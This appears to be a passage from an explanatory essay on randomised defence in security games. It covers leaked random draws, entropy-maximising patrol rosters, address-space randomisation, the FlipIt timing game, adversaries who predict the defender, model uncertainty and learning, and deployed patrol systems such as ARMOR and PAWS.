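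Randomisation can still help when the draw sometimes leaks. Suppose the attacker learns the draw before a fraction f of its attacks, perhaps by bribing a dispatcher. The expected loss in the two-site game is then 4f + 2(1 − f) = 2 + 2f. This reaches 3, the loss from always guarding the first site, when f is one half. Guarding the first site two thirds of the time is therefore still the best plan if f is below one half, but above that the defender should keep the guard there all the time. Making the draw shortly before the shift and telling only the guard would keep f low.

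### Why people make poor lotteries

People who try to make up a random sequence usually switch too often. Suppose a dispatcher in the two-site game chooses the guard's post by feel and thinks two days in a row at the second site would look careless, so after a day there, the guard always goes to the first site. After a day at the first site, the guard is equally likely to go to either.

Over a year, this guard spends two thirds of the days at the first site, as the minimax strategy requires. But an attacker who saw where the guard was yesterday can cause an expected loss of 3 every day, so the dispatcher's habit cancels the whole benefit of randomising. If the guard was at the second site yesterday, that site is certain to be unguarded today, and attacking it causes a loss of 3. If the guard was at the first site, that site is unguarded half the time, and attacking it causes an expected loss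 of half of 6, which is also 3.

A slight bias does much less harm than a pattern. If a faulty lottery sends the guard to the first site 64 per cent of the time, but each day's draw is independent, the worst-case expected loss rises only from 2 to 2.16. The most important property of a random source is therefore that nobody can predict the next draw from the earlier ones.

The source also needs too many possible starting points for an attacker to check. A defender could draw from RAND's book of a million random digits, starting at a secret place. The digits are random, but an attacker with a copy has only a million places to check, and about a month of watching the guard would almost always reveal the right one. Software can have the same weakness, because most programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed. If the seed is the second of the day when someone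 pressed a button, only 86,400 rosters are possible.

A cryptographic generator takes a long seed, typically 128 bits or more, from physical noise such as fluctuations in a circuit. Its designers choose the calculation so that even someone who has seen all past output can't feasibly predict the next output. The defender still has to stop the attacker from tampering with the generator or reading its screen.

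### What one sighting gives away

Even a flawless random draw of guard positions can leak information, because the positions depend on one another. If all the guards are on duty, an attacker who sees one at a target knows that fewer are left for the others. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) shows how much an attacker can gain from seeing whether a single target is guarded before striking. Its example is a zero-sum game with two guards and four targets, and the table gives the defender's payoffs.

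| | Guard present | No guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on target 1 or 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Attack on target 3 or 4 | 2 | −1 |

If nothing leaks, the defender should guard targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each, and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each. An attack on any target then has an expected payoff of zero.

The simplest roster with this coverage puts the guards at targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 and at targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3. An attacker who can see target 1 knows where both guards are. If target 1 is guarded, which happens two thirds of the time, the attacker hits target 3 or 4 and the defender loses 1. Otherwise the attacker hits target 1 and the defender loses 2. The defender's average loss is 4/3.

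Another roster gives each target the same coverage as before but uses all six pairs. The guards are at targets 1 and 2 with probability 10/27, at targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/27, and at each of the four mixed pairs with probability 4/27. An attacker who sees a guard at target 1 now has to guess where the other guard is. The expected loss in that case is 1/3, whichever other target the attacker picks, and the expected loss overall falls to 8/9.

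If the defender knows that target 1 is the one that leaks, it can do better still by always guarding it, so the attacker learns nothing by watching it. The second guard goes to target 2 with probability 5/9 and to targets 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each. The expected loss is 1/3, the lowest possible. But this roster does badly if the attacker is watching target 2 instead.

| Roster | Expected loss, no leak | Attacker sees target 1 | Attacker sees target 2 |
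|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All six pairs | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Target 1 always guarded | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.44 |

A defender seldom knows which target leaks. In a follow-up, Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, therefore recommended a remedy that needs no such knowledge. The defender first calculates the best coverage as if nothing leaked. Among all the rosters with that coverage, it then picks the most random one, meaning the one with the highest entropy,

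H = −Σₛ pₛ log pₛ,

where pₛ is the probability of arrangement s. Entropy is low when a few arrangements come up most of the time and high when many arrangements have similar probabilities. In the example, the roster with the highest entropy is close to the six-pair roster above. It uses the pair of targets 1 and 2 about 38 per cent of the time, each mixed pair 14 per cent and the pair of targets 3 and 4 about 5 per cent. Its expected loss is 0.91, whichever target the attacker watches.

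The remedy conflicts with the usual way of computing rosters, which looks for a short list of arrangements. Short lists are easier to compute, but they also make the roster easier for an attacker to work out. In simulated games with 100 flights, Xu and colleagues found that the standard method for scheduling air marshals used 53 arrangements on average. When they drew 100,000 times from the most random schedule, nearly every draw gave a different arrangement.

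Moving patrols can leak even more information. In another of their examples, two rangers cover four areas of a park in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, following one of three plans. A poacher who checks a single area in the morning can always identify an area that will have no ranger in the afternoon. Under the most random schedule, the link between early and late positions weakens as the day goes on. In simulations with nine areas and nine time steps, an attacker who saw six of the areas at the start did little better than one who saw none.

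The most random schedule is also harder to manipulate than one adjusted to a suspected leak. A defender who makes that adjustment puts more guards at the leaking target, so an attacker can spread a false rumour of a leak to draw guards away from another target. In tests with 20 targets and six patrollers, the adjusted schedule beat the most random one only when the defender knew exactly which target was leaking.

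Computing the most random schedule is intractable in general for patrols that move, although Xu and colleagues found quick methods for small numbers of patrols and for round-trip flights. When guards can go anywhere, a simple alternative is to lay the targets' probabilities end to end as strips, as in the earlier method, but shuffle the strips before each draw. Xu and colleagues showed in 2015 that shuffling keeps the coverage the same, and in their tests it protected almost exactly as well as maximising entropy.

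Sometimes no other roster gives the defender the same coverage. In the earlier example with two guards and targets worth 10, 8, 5 and 2, only one randomised roster produces the best coverage. If the attacker can see whether the richest target is guarded before striking, the expected loss rises from 2.35 to 4.7. The defender can reduce this loss only by accepting different coverage or hiding the guard better.

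### Repeated guesses

If a defence stops each independent attempt with probability q, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is 1 − qᵏ. If q is 99 per cent, an attacker has an even chance of success within 69 attempts and a 99 per cent chance within 459.

Catching the attacker after a failure changes this completely. Suppose each failed attempt leads to the attacker's capture with probability d. Even an attacker with unlimited patience then succeeds with a probability of only

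(1 − q) / (1 − q + qd).

With q at 99 per cent, this is 100 per cent if the defender never catches a failure, about 9 per cent if it catches one in ten, and about 2 per cent if it catches half.

Defenders of computer systems often hope to get a similar benefit by changing the secret before the attacker can guess it. Address-space randomisation, a well-known historical case, places parts of a program at random positions in memory each time the program starts. Many attacks work only if the attacker knows where a particular piece of code is. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, studied a version that chose among 2¹⁶ = 65,536 positions on the 32-bit computers of the time.

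If the position stays fixed, the attacker can rule out one position with each wrong guess, and needs about 32,768 guesses on average, half of the 65,536 possible positions. If the defender redraws the position after every guess, wrong guesses rule nothing out. Each guess then succeeds with probability 1/65,536, and the average rises to 65,536. No other schedule of redrawing can do better, so redrawing at most doubles the average number of guesses. Choosing among twice as many positions would have the same effect.

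Redrawing removes the attacker's certainty of success. After 65,536 guesses, an attacker is certain to have found a fixed position, while a redrawn one has a 37 per cent chance of surviving. But an attacker who can make that many guesses can usually make 200,000, which reduces the chance of survival to below 5 per cent.

Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, confirmed the factor of two but found that redrawing helps much more when the attacker has to discover a secret in stages. Suppose a key consists of four bytes, each with 256 possible values, and the attacker can test one byte at a time. The attacker needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses, instead of up to 4.3 billion to guess the whole key at once. If the defender replaces the key after every 100 guesses, the attacker has to start again each time, and its chance of success within 1,024 guesses falls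 from 100 per cent to about 1 per cent. Replacing the key after every four guesses reduces the chance to about one in 17 million.

Replacing a secret also helps if it has leaked in some other way, because the stolen copy stops working, but it doesn't help against an attack that never needed the secret.

Punishing wrong guesses is harder online than at a guarded gate. A wrong guess at a memory position usually crashes the program, so the defender can count crashes, but Shacham and colleagues doubted that the count would help much. An administrator may react too slowly. A program that shuts down after a crash gives attackers an easy way to take the service offline. Blocking the computer that sent the guess fails if the attacker controls thousands of computers and uses each only once. An attacker can also avoid setting off an alarm set at ten crashes a minute by causing only nine.

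A crude limit on guessing can be enough if the secret has many possible values, but it is almost useless if there are few. At nine guesses a minute, finding one position among 65,536 takes about two and a half days on average. Newer 64-bit computers leave room for at least 2⁴⁰ positions, according to Shacham and colleagues, and at the same rate the search would take more than 100,000 years.

### Random timing

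A defender may also need to hide when it will act. In FlipIt, a game by van Dijk and colleagues, a defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource, such as an account. Either player can take it over completely at any moment. For example, the defender might reset the password, and the attacker might steal the new one. The other player doesn't notice the change until it makes a move itself. Each player's score is the share of time it is in control, minus a penalty proportional to how often it moves.

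Many organisations used to require a new password every 90 days. An attacker who breaks in and learns when the last reset was can work out the dates of all the later ones. The attacker can then break in again just after each reset and control the account almost all the time. Some models, including the one in *BG-FlipIn* (2025), have each player move at regular intervals from a random starting time. The random start hides the schedule only until the attacker learns the time of one reset.

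The alternative is memoryless timing, in which the chance of a reset in the next hour is always the same, however long ago the last one was. The gaps between resets then follow an exponential distribution. An attacker who knows the average gap and the exact time of the last reset still can't tell when the next one will come. van Dijk and colleagues proved that the attacker's best reply is to ignore this information and break in at regular intervals, or not to play at all. If x is the attacker's interval divided by the defender's average gap, the attacker is in control for a share of the time equal to

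(1 − e⁻ˣ) / x.

Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues applied the game to company email in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*. As an illustration, they put the cost of a reset at $17, mostly in staff time, and the value of controlling the account at $2 a day. Suppose a break-in costs the attacker $10, within the range of underground prices they cite. If resets come at random moments, 90 days apart on average, the attacker does best to break in every 34 days. It then controls the account about 83 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent under the fixed schedule. The defender spends the same on resets in both cases.

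Random timing can also leave an attacker in control for longer. Suppose an attacker has no information about the resets and breaks in at an arbitrary moment. If resets come exactly every 90 days, it keeps control for 45 days on average. If they are memoryless with the same average gap, it keeps control for 90 days on average, because an arbitrary moment is more likely to fall in a long gap. Van Dijk and colleagues showed that, against an attacker who can't observe anything, regular resets from a random starting time are better than any other independent random gaps with the same average.

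They also tested a compromise in which the defender waits a fixed time after each move and then a memoryless random time. The fixed wait avoids wasting money on two resets in quick succession, and the random wait keeps the exact time of the next reset unpredictable. In simulations against an attacker who always learned the time of the last move, this compromise improved the defender's score by 15 to 140 per cent over purely memoryless timing.

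If the defender's moves are cheap enough, their timing doesn't have to be secret. An attacker who pays $10 to control an account worth $2 a day needs at least five days to break even, so a defender who resets the password every four days can publish the schedule. At $17 a reset, that would cost more than the account is worth, but replacing a cryptographic key is much cheaper. In another example from Bowers and colleagues, an attack that steals all of a company's 10,000 keys costs $10,000, and each stolen key earns the attacker $4 a year. The attack takes three months to pay for itself, so the company can make it unprofitable by replacing its keys slightly more often than that. At $1 per replacement, this costs about $4 per key per year.

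### An adversary who predicts the defender

The hardest case is an adversary who can predict whatever the defender will do. Habryka (2025), in *Diagonalization*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, calls one agent strictly more competent than another if it can, with little effort, predict everything the other will do, including how the other will react to being predicted. The stronger agent can then treat the weaker one as part of its surroundings and pick the action with the best result. Habryka argues that the weaker agent's best option is minimax, which means acting as if the opponent will reply perfectly.

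Habryka supports this with rock, paper, scissors. Suppose Alice predicts that Bob will play rock, so she plays paper. If Bob could predict Alice equally well, he would foresee paper and play scissors, and Alice's prediction would have been wrong. Two players therefore can't both predict each other perfectly and act on their predictions. If they reason about each other without contradiction, they must end up at an equilibrium, where both play minimax.

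The argument is sound, but "everything the other will do" can mean two things. If the adversary predicts Bob's odds but not the move he draws, he can break even by choosing each move one third of the time. If it also predicts the draw, he loses every round, whatever odds he chose. In the two-site game, the defender can limit the loss to 2 against an adversary that predicts only the odds. Against one that also predicts the draw, the smallest possible loss is 3, which the defender gets by always guarding the same site. Keeping the draw secret therefore reduces the defender's loss by 1, and when it can't be kept secret, the minimax strategy in this game is not to randomise.

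Habryka also recommends making oneself "erratic and unpredictable", arguing that the adversary will then have to run its model many more times to predict the behaviour. A commenter on the essay objected that this confuses the mixed strategy of game theory, which works "assuming you have a hidden source of randomness", with doing something the opponent doesn't expect. The unexpected move can work against an opponent who predicts the defender imperfectly, but a perfect predictor will foresee it and may have wanted the defender to make it.

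The commenter is right. The dispatcher who avoided repeats produced a roster that looked irregular but followed a rule an observer could learn. Watching that roster for longer would help an attacker, but watching a real lottery would only confirm the odds, and the minimax strategy is chosen on the assumption that the attacker already knows them.

The commenter suggested that someone whom an adversary can predict completely should follow a fixed protocol and do as few unusual things as possible, since the adversary could trigger any extra reaction. In a game with a complete payoff table, giving up options can't help the defender, because it could keep them and not use them. The advice makes sense when the defender doesn't know all the consequences of its own reactions, as when a caller with a clever story persuades a bank clerk to skip a security check.

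Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues that randomness is useful only against an opponent. If a random choice beats some fixed choice when there is no opponent, he argues, someone who understands why should be able to find a fixed choice that is at least as good. He accepts randomness in cryptography and in games such as rock, paper, scissors, where it stops an opponent from using their intelligence. He would also replace the phrase "in the worst case" with a description of an adversary who can read one's whole mind except the random bits.

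The first part of this view is simple arithmetic for a defender who knows the probabilities it faces, since a mixture of plans can't do better on average than the best plan in it. In practice, finding the best fixed plan may take more work than choosing one at random, so there is good reason to randomise even when nobody is trying to cause harm. Even an ordinary hacker who has read a program's code can construct the input that slows it down most, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's argument pointed out.

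Everything else depends on Yudkowsky's exception for the random bits, which the adversary must not know. This assumption is fairly safe against an adversary that relies on intelligence alone. Even with a perfect model of the defender's mind, it can't deduce the result of a physical process outside that mind, such as noise in a circuit, if it has no access to the device. A stronger adversary would have to steal the result, for example by breaking into the computer that stores it.

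The defender also has to act on the draw, and this can reveal it. Unlike a random key, which can stay hidden for as long as it is in use, a guard standing at a gate is visible. If the attacker can look at both sites and strike before the guard can move, it doesn't need to predict the draw, and the defender loses 3, just as it would with a guard at a fixed post.

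## What happens to the guarantee when the model is wrong?

A defender that keeps its random draw secret can still lose more than the value of the game if the payoff table or its model of the attacker is wrong. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) points out that a calculated strategy can only be as good as the game it was calculated from. If the table underestimates a loss, the bound on expected loss rises by an amount the defender can work out. Omitting an attack from the table can be much worse, because it may leave the defender with no useful bound.

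### Payoffs known only within a range

In the two-site game, guarding the first site two thirds of the time caps the expected loss at 2 if a breach causes a loss of 6 there and 3 at the second site. Suppose the defender is unsure of these figures and thinks the loss could be anywhere from 6 to 12 at the first site and from 3 to 4 at the second.

A higher figure can only increase the expected loss, whatever the odds, so the defender can use the top of each range. Guarding the first site with probability 12/(12 + 4) = 3/4 caps the expected loss at 3 for all figures within the ranges. Under the old odds, it could have reached 4. If the low figures are right, the cautious odds give a cap of 2.25 instead of 2.

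A defender needs to know the attacker's own payoffs only when trying to beat minimax by predicting the target. The publicity-seeker described earlier values the first site at 3 and the second, a landmark, at 6. Against this attacker, guarding the first site slightly more than one third of the time cuts the expected loss to about 1, but the plan fails if those values are wrong.

*Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) presents a method that takes a lowest and a highest value for each of the attacker's payoffs and finds the coverage with the best worst case over all values in those ranges. Suppose the publicity-seeker values the first site at between 2 and 4 and the landmark at between 5 and 7. If the guard is at the first site with probability p, the attacker can expect at least 5p from the landmark and at most 4(1 − p) from the first site. Once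 p is above 4/9, the landmark is better for every attacker within the ranges. The defender therefore guards the first site slightly more than 4/9 of the time and expects to lose about 1.33. If the guard were there only one third of the time, an attacker who valued the first site at 4 and the landmark at 5 would hit the first site, and the defender's expected loss would be 4.

Wider ranges push the plan towards minimax. If h is the attacker's highest possible value for the first site and l the lowest for the landmark, the expected loss is 3h/(h + l). This reaches 2 when h is twice l. Beyond that point, the defender should play minimax and ignore its beliefs about the attacker.

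For larger games, the method guesses a loss and checks whether the defender has enough guards to guarantee losing no more than that. Each target needs enough coverage either to keep the expected loss there down to the guess or to ensure that no attacker within the ranges would choose it. With a guess of 1.33 in the example, the landmark needs coverage of 5/9. The attacker can then expect at least 2.22 from the landmark, so the first site needs coverage of 1 − 2.22/4 = 4/9 to deter the attacker. The two add up to exactly one guard. The computer repeats the check with higher or lower guesses until the answer is as precise as the defender wants. In tests, the method solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact method needed for 300.

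The main alternative to using ranges is to give each payoff a full probability distribution, which is harder for experts to supply and harder to compute with. Kiekintveld and colleagues also tested their method on such games, after converting the distributions to ranges. It beat the best existing method when all values in a range were equally likely, and did slightly worse when they followed a bell curve. Planning for the average payoffs as if they were certain did badly in every test.

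The ranges can also be wrong. If the attacker in the example values both sites at 5, it will hit the first site, and the expected loss will be 3.33 instead of 1.33. The minimax strategy would still have kept the expected loss to 2.

### Attackers who make mistakes

So far the attacker has always chosen the best target. Real attackers misjudge odds and payoffs, and the usual model of their mistakes is quantal response. If Uⱼ is the attacker's expected payoff from target j, the probability of an attack there is

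qⱼ = exp(λUⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ).

The number λ measures how rational the attacker is. At λ = 0 the attacker picks a target at random, and as λ grows its choice approaches the best response. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments with people playing security games typically give values between 0.5 and 2. At those values, a target worth one point more than another is between 1.6 and 7.4 times as likely to be attacked. A λ estimated in one game does not automatically apply to another, because its meaning depends on the units of the payoffs.

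The example of the publicity-seeker shows how such mistakes can affect a defender's plan. The table gives the defender's expected loss under four plans. The last column is for an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible.

| Plan | Chance that the guard is at the first site | Perfect publicity-seeker | Publicity-seeker with λ = 1 | Damage-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | just over 0.33 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
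| Payoff ranges | just over 0.44 | 1.33 | 1.87 | 3.33 |
| Best against λ = 1 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.77 | 2.88 |
| Minimax | 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The Stackelberg plan makes the two sites almost equally attractive, so an attacker who makes mistakes picks the wrong one about half the time. The defender then loses more than it would with the minimax strategy. The plan designed for λ = 1 makes the landmark clearly better for the attacker, so the attacker is less likely to pick the wrong site.

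Compared with minimax, the λ = 1 plan lowers the defender's loss by 0.23 if the defender has judged the attacker correctly, but raises it by 0.88 if the attacker is really a damage-seeker. The minimax strategy has the smallest worst-case loss. When it is the only strategy that does, as here, any change made to exploit a mistake must raise the worst-case loss.

Rahman and colleagues argue that planning for an attacker's mistakes helps protect a defender who has misjudged the attacker. They studied networks in which a defender disguises a trap as a real machine, choosing at random which machine to imitate. In their main game, with 16 machines, the best Stackelberg plan left the attacker indifferent between five of them. The defender's payoff was −76.92 under the usual assumption that ties are broken in the defender's favour. A quantal attacker picks all five equally often because their payoffs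 are equal, and this lowered the defender's payoff to about −77.4. With an older system for scoring the same vulnerabilities, nine machines tied, and the payoff fell from −63.1 to about −80.

The paper then tested every combination of six assumed and six true values of λ in four games. The plan designed for a quantal attacker beat the Stackelberg plan in all 144 cases, even when the assumed λ was 50 and the true one was 0.5. But in the main game it gained less than half a point. The paper also reports gains of 46 to 175 per cent across 25 variations of the payoffs, but these percentages depend on where zero falls on the payoff scale, so the number of wins is better evidence than their size.

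The plan also held up fairly well against attackers who did not follow the quantal formula. Among 18 kinds of attacker, it did better than the Stackelberg plan against twelve, about the same against two and slightly worse against four. It did up to 0.24 points worse against attackers who usually or always chose a single best target, and up to 1.08 points better against one who settled near-ties in the way that hurt the defender most. Defenders therefore had little to lose by using it instead of the Stackelberg plan. But both networks use the same eight software flaws, and the attacker strikes only once. The comparison also left out minimax, so the result applies only to defenders who would otherwise have relied on the Stackelberg plan.

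An attacker who makes mistakes can be more dangerous than a perfect one. In the eight-machine game, the defender's best payoff was −48.94 against a perfect attacker but −51.19 against one with λ = 0.5. This is possible because the game is not zero-sum, so a mistake that lowers the attacker's payoff may lower the defender's even more.

People also change their behaviour after an attack succeeds or fails. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises earlier models for ignoring this, and for assuming that enough data from the first few rounds will produce a reliable model of the attacker.

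### Learning from repeated attacks

A defender who faces repeated attacks can adjust the probabilities of its strategies without a model of the attacker. One method, multiplicative weights, starts by giving every pure strategy a weight of 1. Before each attack, the defender draws a strategy with probabilities proportional to the weights. Afterwards, it calculates what each strategy would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies that strategy's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss and η is a small number that sets how fast the weights change.

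In the two-site game, the defender starts by guarding each site half the time. If it expects 100 attacks, a good choice of η is about 0.24. After an attack on the first site, the weight for guarding the second falls to 0.79, and the chance of guarding the first rises to 56 per cent. If the next attack hits the second site, where the possible loss is half as large, that chance falls to 53 per cent.

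Let L be the defender's total expected loss over T attacks, L* the total loss of the best single strategy in hindsight, and N the number of strategies. The defender's regret is L − L*. The weights add up to N at the start. If the defender's expected loss in an attack is m, that attack multiplies their sum by at most exp(−ηm + η²/8). But the sum can't fall below the weight of the best strategy, which ends at exp(−ηL*). Therefore

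N exp(−ηL + η²T/8) ≥ exp(−ηL*), and so L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives a regret of at most √(T ln N / 2). This bound grows with the square root of T, so the regret per attack shrinks towards zero. In the two-site game, it is at most 0.35 after 100 attacks and 0.035 after 10,000. In hindsight, one of the two fixed posts always has an average loss of 2 or less. A learning defender can therefore keep its expected loss per attack to at most 2.35 after 100 attacks without having to solve the game.

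Learning is harder when attackers see the defender's odds before they strike, because the defender must compare infinitely many mixed strategies. Its loss can also jump when a tiny change in the odds sends the attacker to a different target. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) solves this problem for a defender who knows which types of attacker exist but not the order in which they will come.

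Suppose every attacker is either a publicity-seeker or a damage-seeker. The publicity-seeker switches to the landmark when the chance of a guard at the first site reaches 1/3, and the damage-seeker switches when it reaches 2/3. Between these points neither changes target, so the defender's loss changes linearly and is lowest at one end of each interval. The defender therefore only needs to compare chances of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, or values just beside them, and can give each a weight.

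With n targets and k types, the same reasoning leaves a finite list, and the regret grows no faster than √(T n² k log(nk)). This assumes the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack. If it sees only which target the attacker hit, the bound grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T, because the defender must use some rounds for test strategies to estimate how common each type is. One version of the method rarely changes its odds, which gives attackers time to observe them and respond as the theory assumes.

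The bound is useful only if attacks are frequent. Ignoring the constant factor, a defender with eight targets and ten attacker types would need to face about 280,000 attacks to get the regret per attack down to 0.1 on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. A website that is constantly probed might face that many attacks, but an airport will not.

The defender also needs a list of the possible attacker types. Balcan and colleagues prove that if attackers can be of any type, no method can guarantee that the regret per attack will shrink. In their example, each attacker goes to a harmless target only if the defender's odds lie in a certain interval. A coin flip decides whether the next attacker's interval is the upper or lower half of the last one, so the defender guesses wrong half the time. In hindsight, odds inside the smallest interval would have sent every attacker to the harmless target.

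Each attacker in this model does what is best for it today. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider an attacker who returns and may accept worse results now to mislead the defender's learning method. For example, a publicity-seeker could hit the first site for a month, until the defender moved its guard there, and then attack the landmark. The paper proposes learning methods that still work when some of the attacker's responses are misleading.

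No-regret learning does not protect against a single irreversible loss. Its regret bound is proportional to the largest possible loss in one attack, and for 100 attacks on two sites it is 5.9 times that amount. The bound can therefore hold even if the first attack destroys the defender.

### When the average is not enough

Minimax has a similar weakness, because it caps only the average loss. In the two-site game, an attacker who hits the first site has a one-in-three chance of causing a loss of 6. If the defender could survive a loss of 3 but not one of 6, it should always guard the first site.

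Most defenders are somewhere in between and would accept a somewhat higher average for a smaller chance of disaster. One way to express this is to replace the expected loss with the entropic risk

(1/θ) ln E[exp(θX)],

where X is the loss and θ says how much the defender dislikes large losses. At θ = 0.5, a one in three chance of losing 6 counts as much as a certain loss of about 4, although its average is only 2. In the two-site game, making this risk equal at both sites gives a guard at the first site with probability (b + 1)/(b + 2), where b = exp(3θ).

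| θ | Chance that the guard is at the first site | Highest chance of losing 6 | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 67% | 33% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 15% | 2.54 |
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 2.86 |
| very large | 100% | 0% | 3 |

The more the defender fears the large loss, the less it randomises. The mathematics does not determine θ, so the defender has to decide how much average loss it will accept to make the worst outcome less likely.

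*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) applies this formula and others like it to both the attacker and the defender in a security game. Both are uncertain about their surroundings, such as where animals will be when poachers arrive. An attacker who dislikes risk may then prefer a mixture of targets to any single one, as an investor prefers a mixture of shares. Even approximating the defender's best randomised strategy is NP-hard.

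Sinha tested the model on 1,592 GPS-collar readings from elephants in Lobéké National Park, with the park divided into ten areas and guarded by two patrols. As the simulated poachers became more averse to risk, they spread their attacks over more areas, and the best response was to concentrate patrols where elephants were most common. Sinha then planned patrols from the first 70 per cent of the readings and tested them on the rest. Allowing for risk aversion did essentially no harm and sometimes helped, mainly when each patrol could cover only one area. It made almost no difference when one pair of patrols could cover up to seven areas.

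This model would not have helped the defender with two sites. It averages over each side's random draws before it applies the risk formula, so it treats a certain loss of 2 the same as a one in three chance of losing 6 to an unlucky draw. The method of Kiekintveld and colleagues averages in the same way. A defender who fears an unlucky draw has to apply the risk formula to the draw itself, as in the table above.

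### Attacks that nobody listed

If an unlisted tunnel into the first site bypasses the guard, no choice of odds can lower the loss of 6, because an attacker using the tunnel causes that loss wherever the guard is posted. The defender needs a new option that works against the tunnel, such as an alarm inside the building. The defender can't calculate how often to use that option until somebody thinks of the tunnel.

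Learning from experience helps only if the defender's set of possible models includes something close to the truth. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) study attackers and defenders who may give the true model a probability of zero in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*. They prove that with their method each side's beliefs settle on the models that best fit its observations, which may still be wrong. Their real example is NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers first took it for ransomware, and many organisations responded as if the attackers wanted money. It was designed to destroy data, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

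Economists have found one setting in which a guarantee does cover unlisted actions. In Carroll (2015), *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, an employer knows some of the actions a worker can take, but there may be others. The employer sees only the output and wants the pay scheme with the best worst case. Carroll proves that a linear scheme, which pays the worker a fixed share of the output, achieves this.

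Suppose the known way of working produces 1,800 at a cost to the worker of 200, and the worker gets one third of the output. The worker is then sure of 600 − 200 = 400, and will use another way only if it pays at least 400 after costs. The employer keeps two thirds of the output, twice what the worker gets, so it can count on at least 800. A bonus of 600 for any output of 900 or more gives a weaker guarantee, because a worker who found a costless way to produce exactly 900 would take the bonus and leave the employer with 300.

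Randomising can raise the employer's guarantee further. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, prove that the employer should draw the worker's share at random, and that the gain can be arbitrarily large. In the example, offering a share of one third nine times out of eleven and 40 per cent otherwise raises the guaranteed average from 800 to about 851. Under the smaller share, the worst unknown action produces 1,200 at no cost to the worker, but a worker with 40 per cent would earn more from the known way of working. As with the guard's post, the gain requires the worker's options to be fixed before the draw. If they could change in response to it, the same lottery would guarantee only about 796.

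Carroll's guarantee rests on the assumption that the worst possible output is zero. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that this excludes actions such as sabotage, which could severely harm the employer, and lists the case that includes them as an open problem for AI. Suppose the worker finds a costless method that produces 1,800 nine times out of ten and otherwise causes 20,000 in damage. Because the worker's pay can't fall below zero, the method is worth 540 to the worker on average, more than the 400 from the known one, but it loses the employer an average of 920.

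An outside attacker is harder to defend against than this worker, because it has no share in what the defender keeps. The defender can still limit the damage from any attack, including those it did not list. If spare equipment reduces the loss from 6 to 3 when the first site is breached, an attacker who comes through the tunnel can cause a loss of only 3, even if the defender never learns that the tunnel exists.

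## Has randomised defence worked in the field?

Since 2007, airport police, air marshals, the US Coast Guard and park rangers have used patrol schedules based on security games. Their experience supports the theory's practical claims that calculated schedules are less predictable than the ones people draw up and can cover valuable targets better with the same staff. It does not test the minimax guarantee, which is a limit on expected loss against a capable attacker who has studied the defence.

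### Five systems

A research group around the computer scientist Milind Tambe developed the five systems in the table. Most of them use the Stackelberg model, as Tambe, Jain and colleagues explain in *Game Theory for Security*.

| System | User | What it schedules |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | Vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols |
| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshal Service | Marshals on international flights |
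| PROTECT | US Coast Guard | Harbour patrols |
| TRUSTS | Los Angeles Sheriff's Department | Fare inspections on the metro |
| PAWS | Rangers in Uganda, Cambodia and elsewhere | Searches for poachers' snares |

ARMOR went into use in August 2007, IRIS in October 2009 and PROTECT in April 2011. The Coast Guard first used PROTECT in Boston, which it chose partly for its simple geography, according to Defense Media Network. PROTECT spread to New York in early 2012 and then to the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, as The Maritime Executive reported in *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

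At least one of the systems has ended. In the lecture *Game Theory and Security*, Tambe (2022) dated PROTECT to 2011–2017 and listed IRIS as deployed since 2009, with no end date. He also said PAWS was reaching about 800 national parks through a software platform called SMART. Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, counted ten years of ARMOR use up to 2017. None of these sources shows that a system was still running in 2026.

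### Why quiet years prove little

A security system is worth having if it makes attacks rarer or less damaging at an acceptable cost. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that deterrence, which may be the main benefit, is generally impossible to measure directly. An evaluator would have to know how many attacks the patrols discouraged.

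Terrorist attacks are also too rare for a simple count to show whether patrols work. Suppose an airport can expect an average of one attack every 20 years. It has a 61 per cent chance of going ten years without an attack even if its new patrols achieve nothing. If the patrols halve the frequency of attacks, the chance rises to 78 per cent, so a decade without an attack is only weak evidence that they work. Even if the patrols deterred every attack, it would take about 60 years without one before the probability of such a run by luck alone fell to 5 per cent.

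Credit card companies can measure how well their fraud detection works because they see fraud every day and can usually tell afterwards which transactions were fraudulent. They can also compare several detection methods on the same data.

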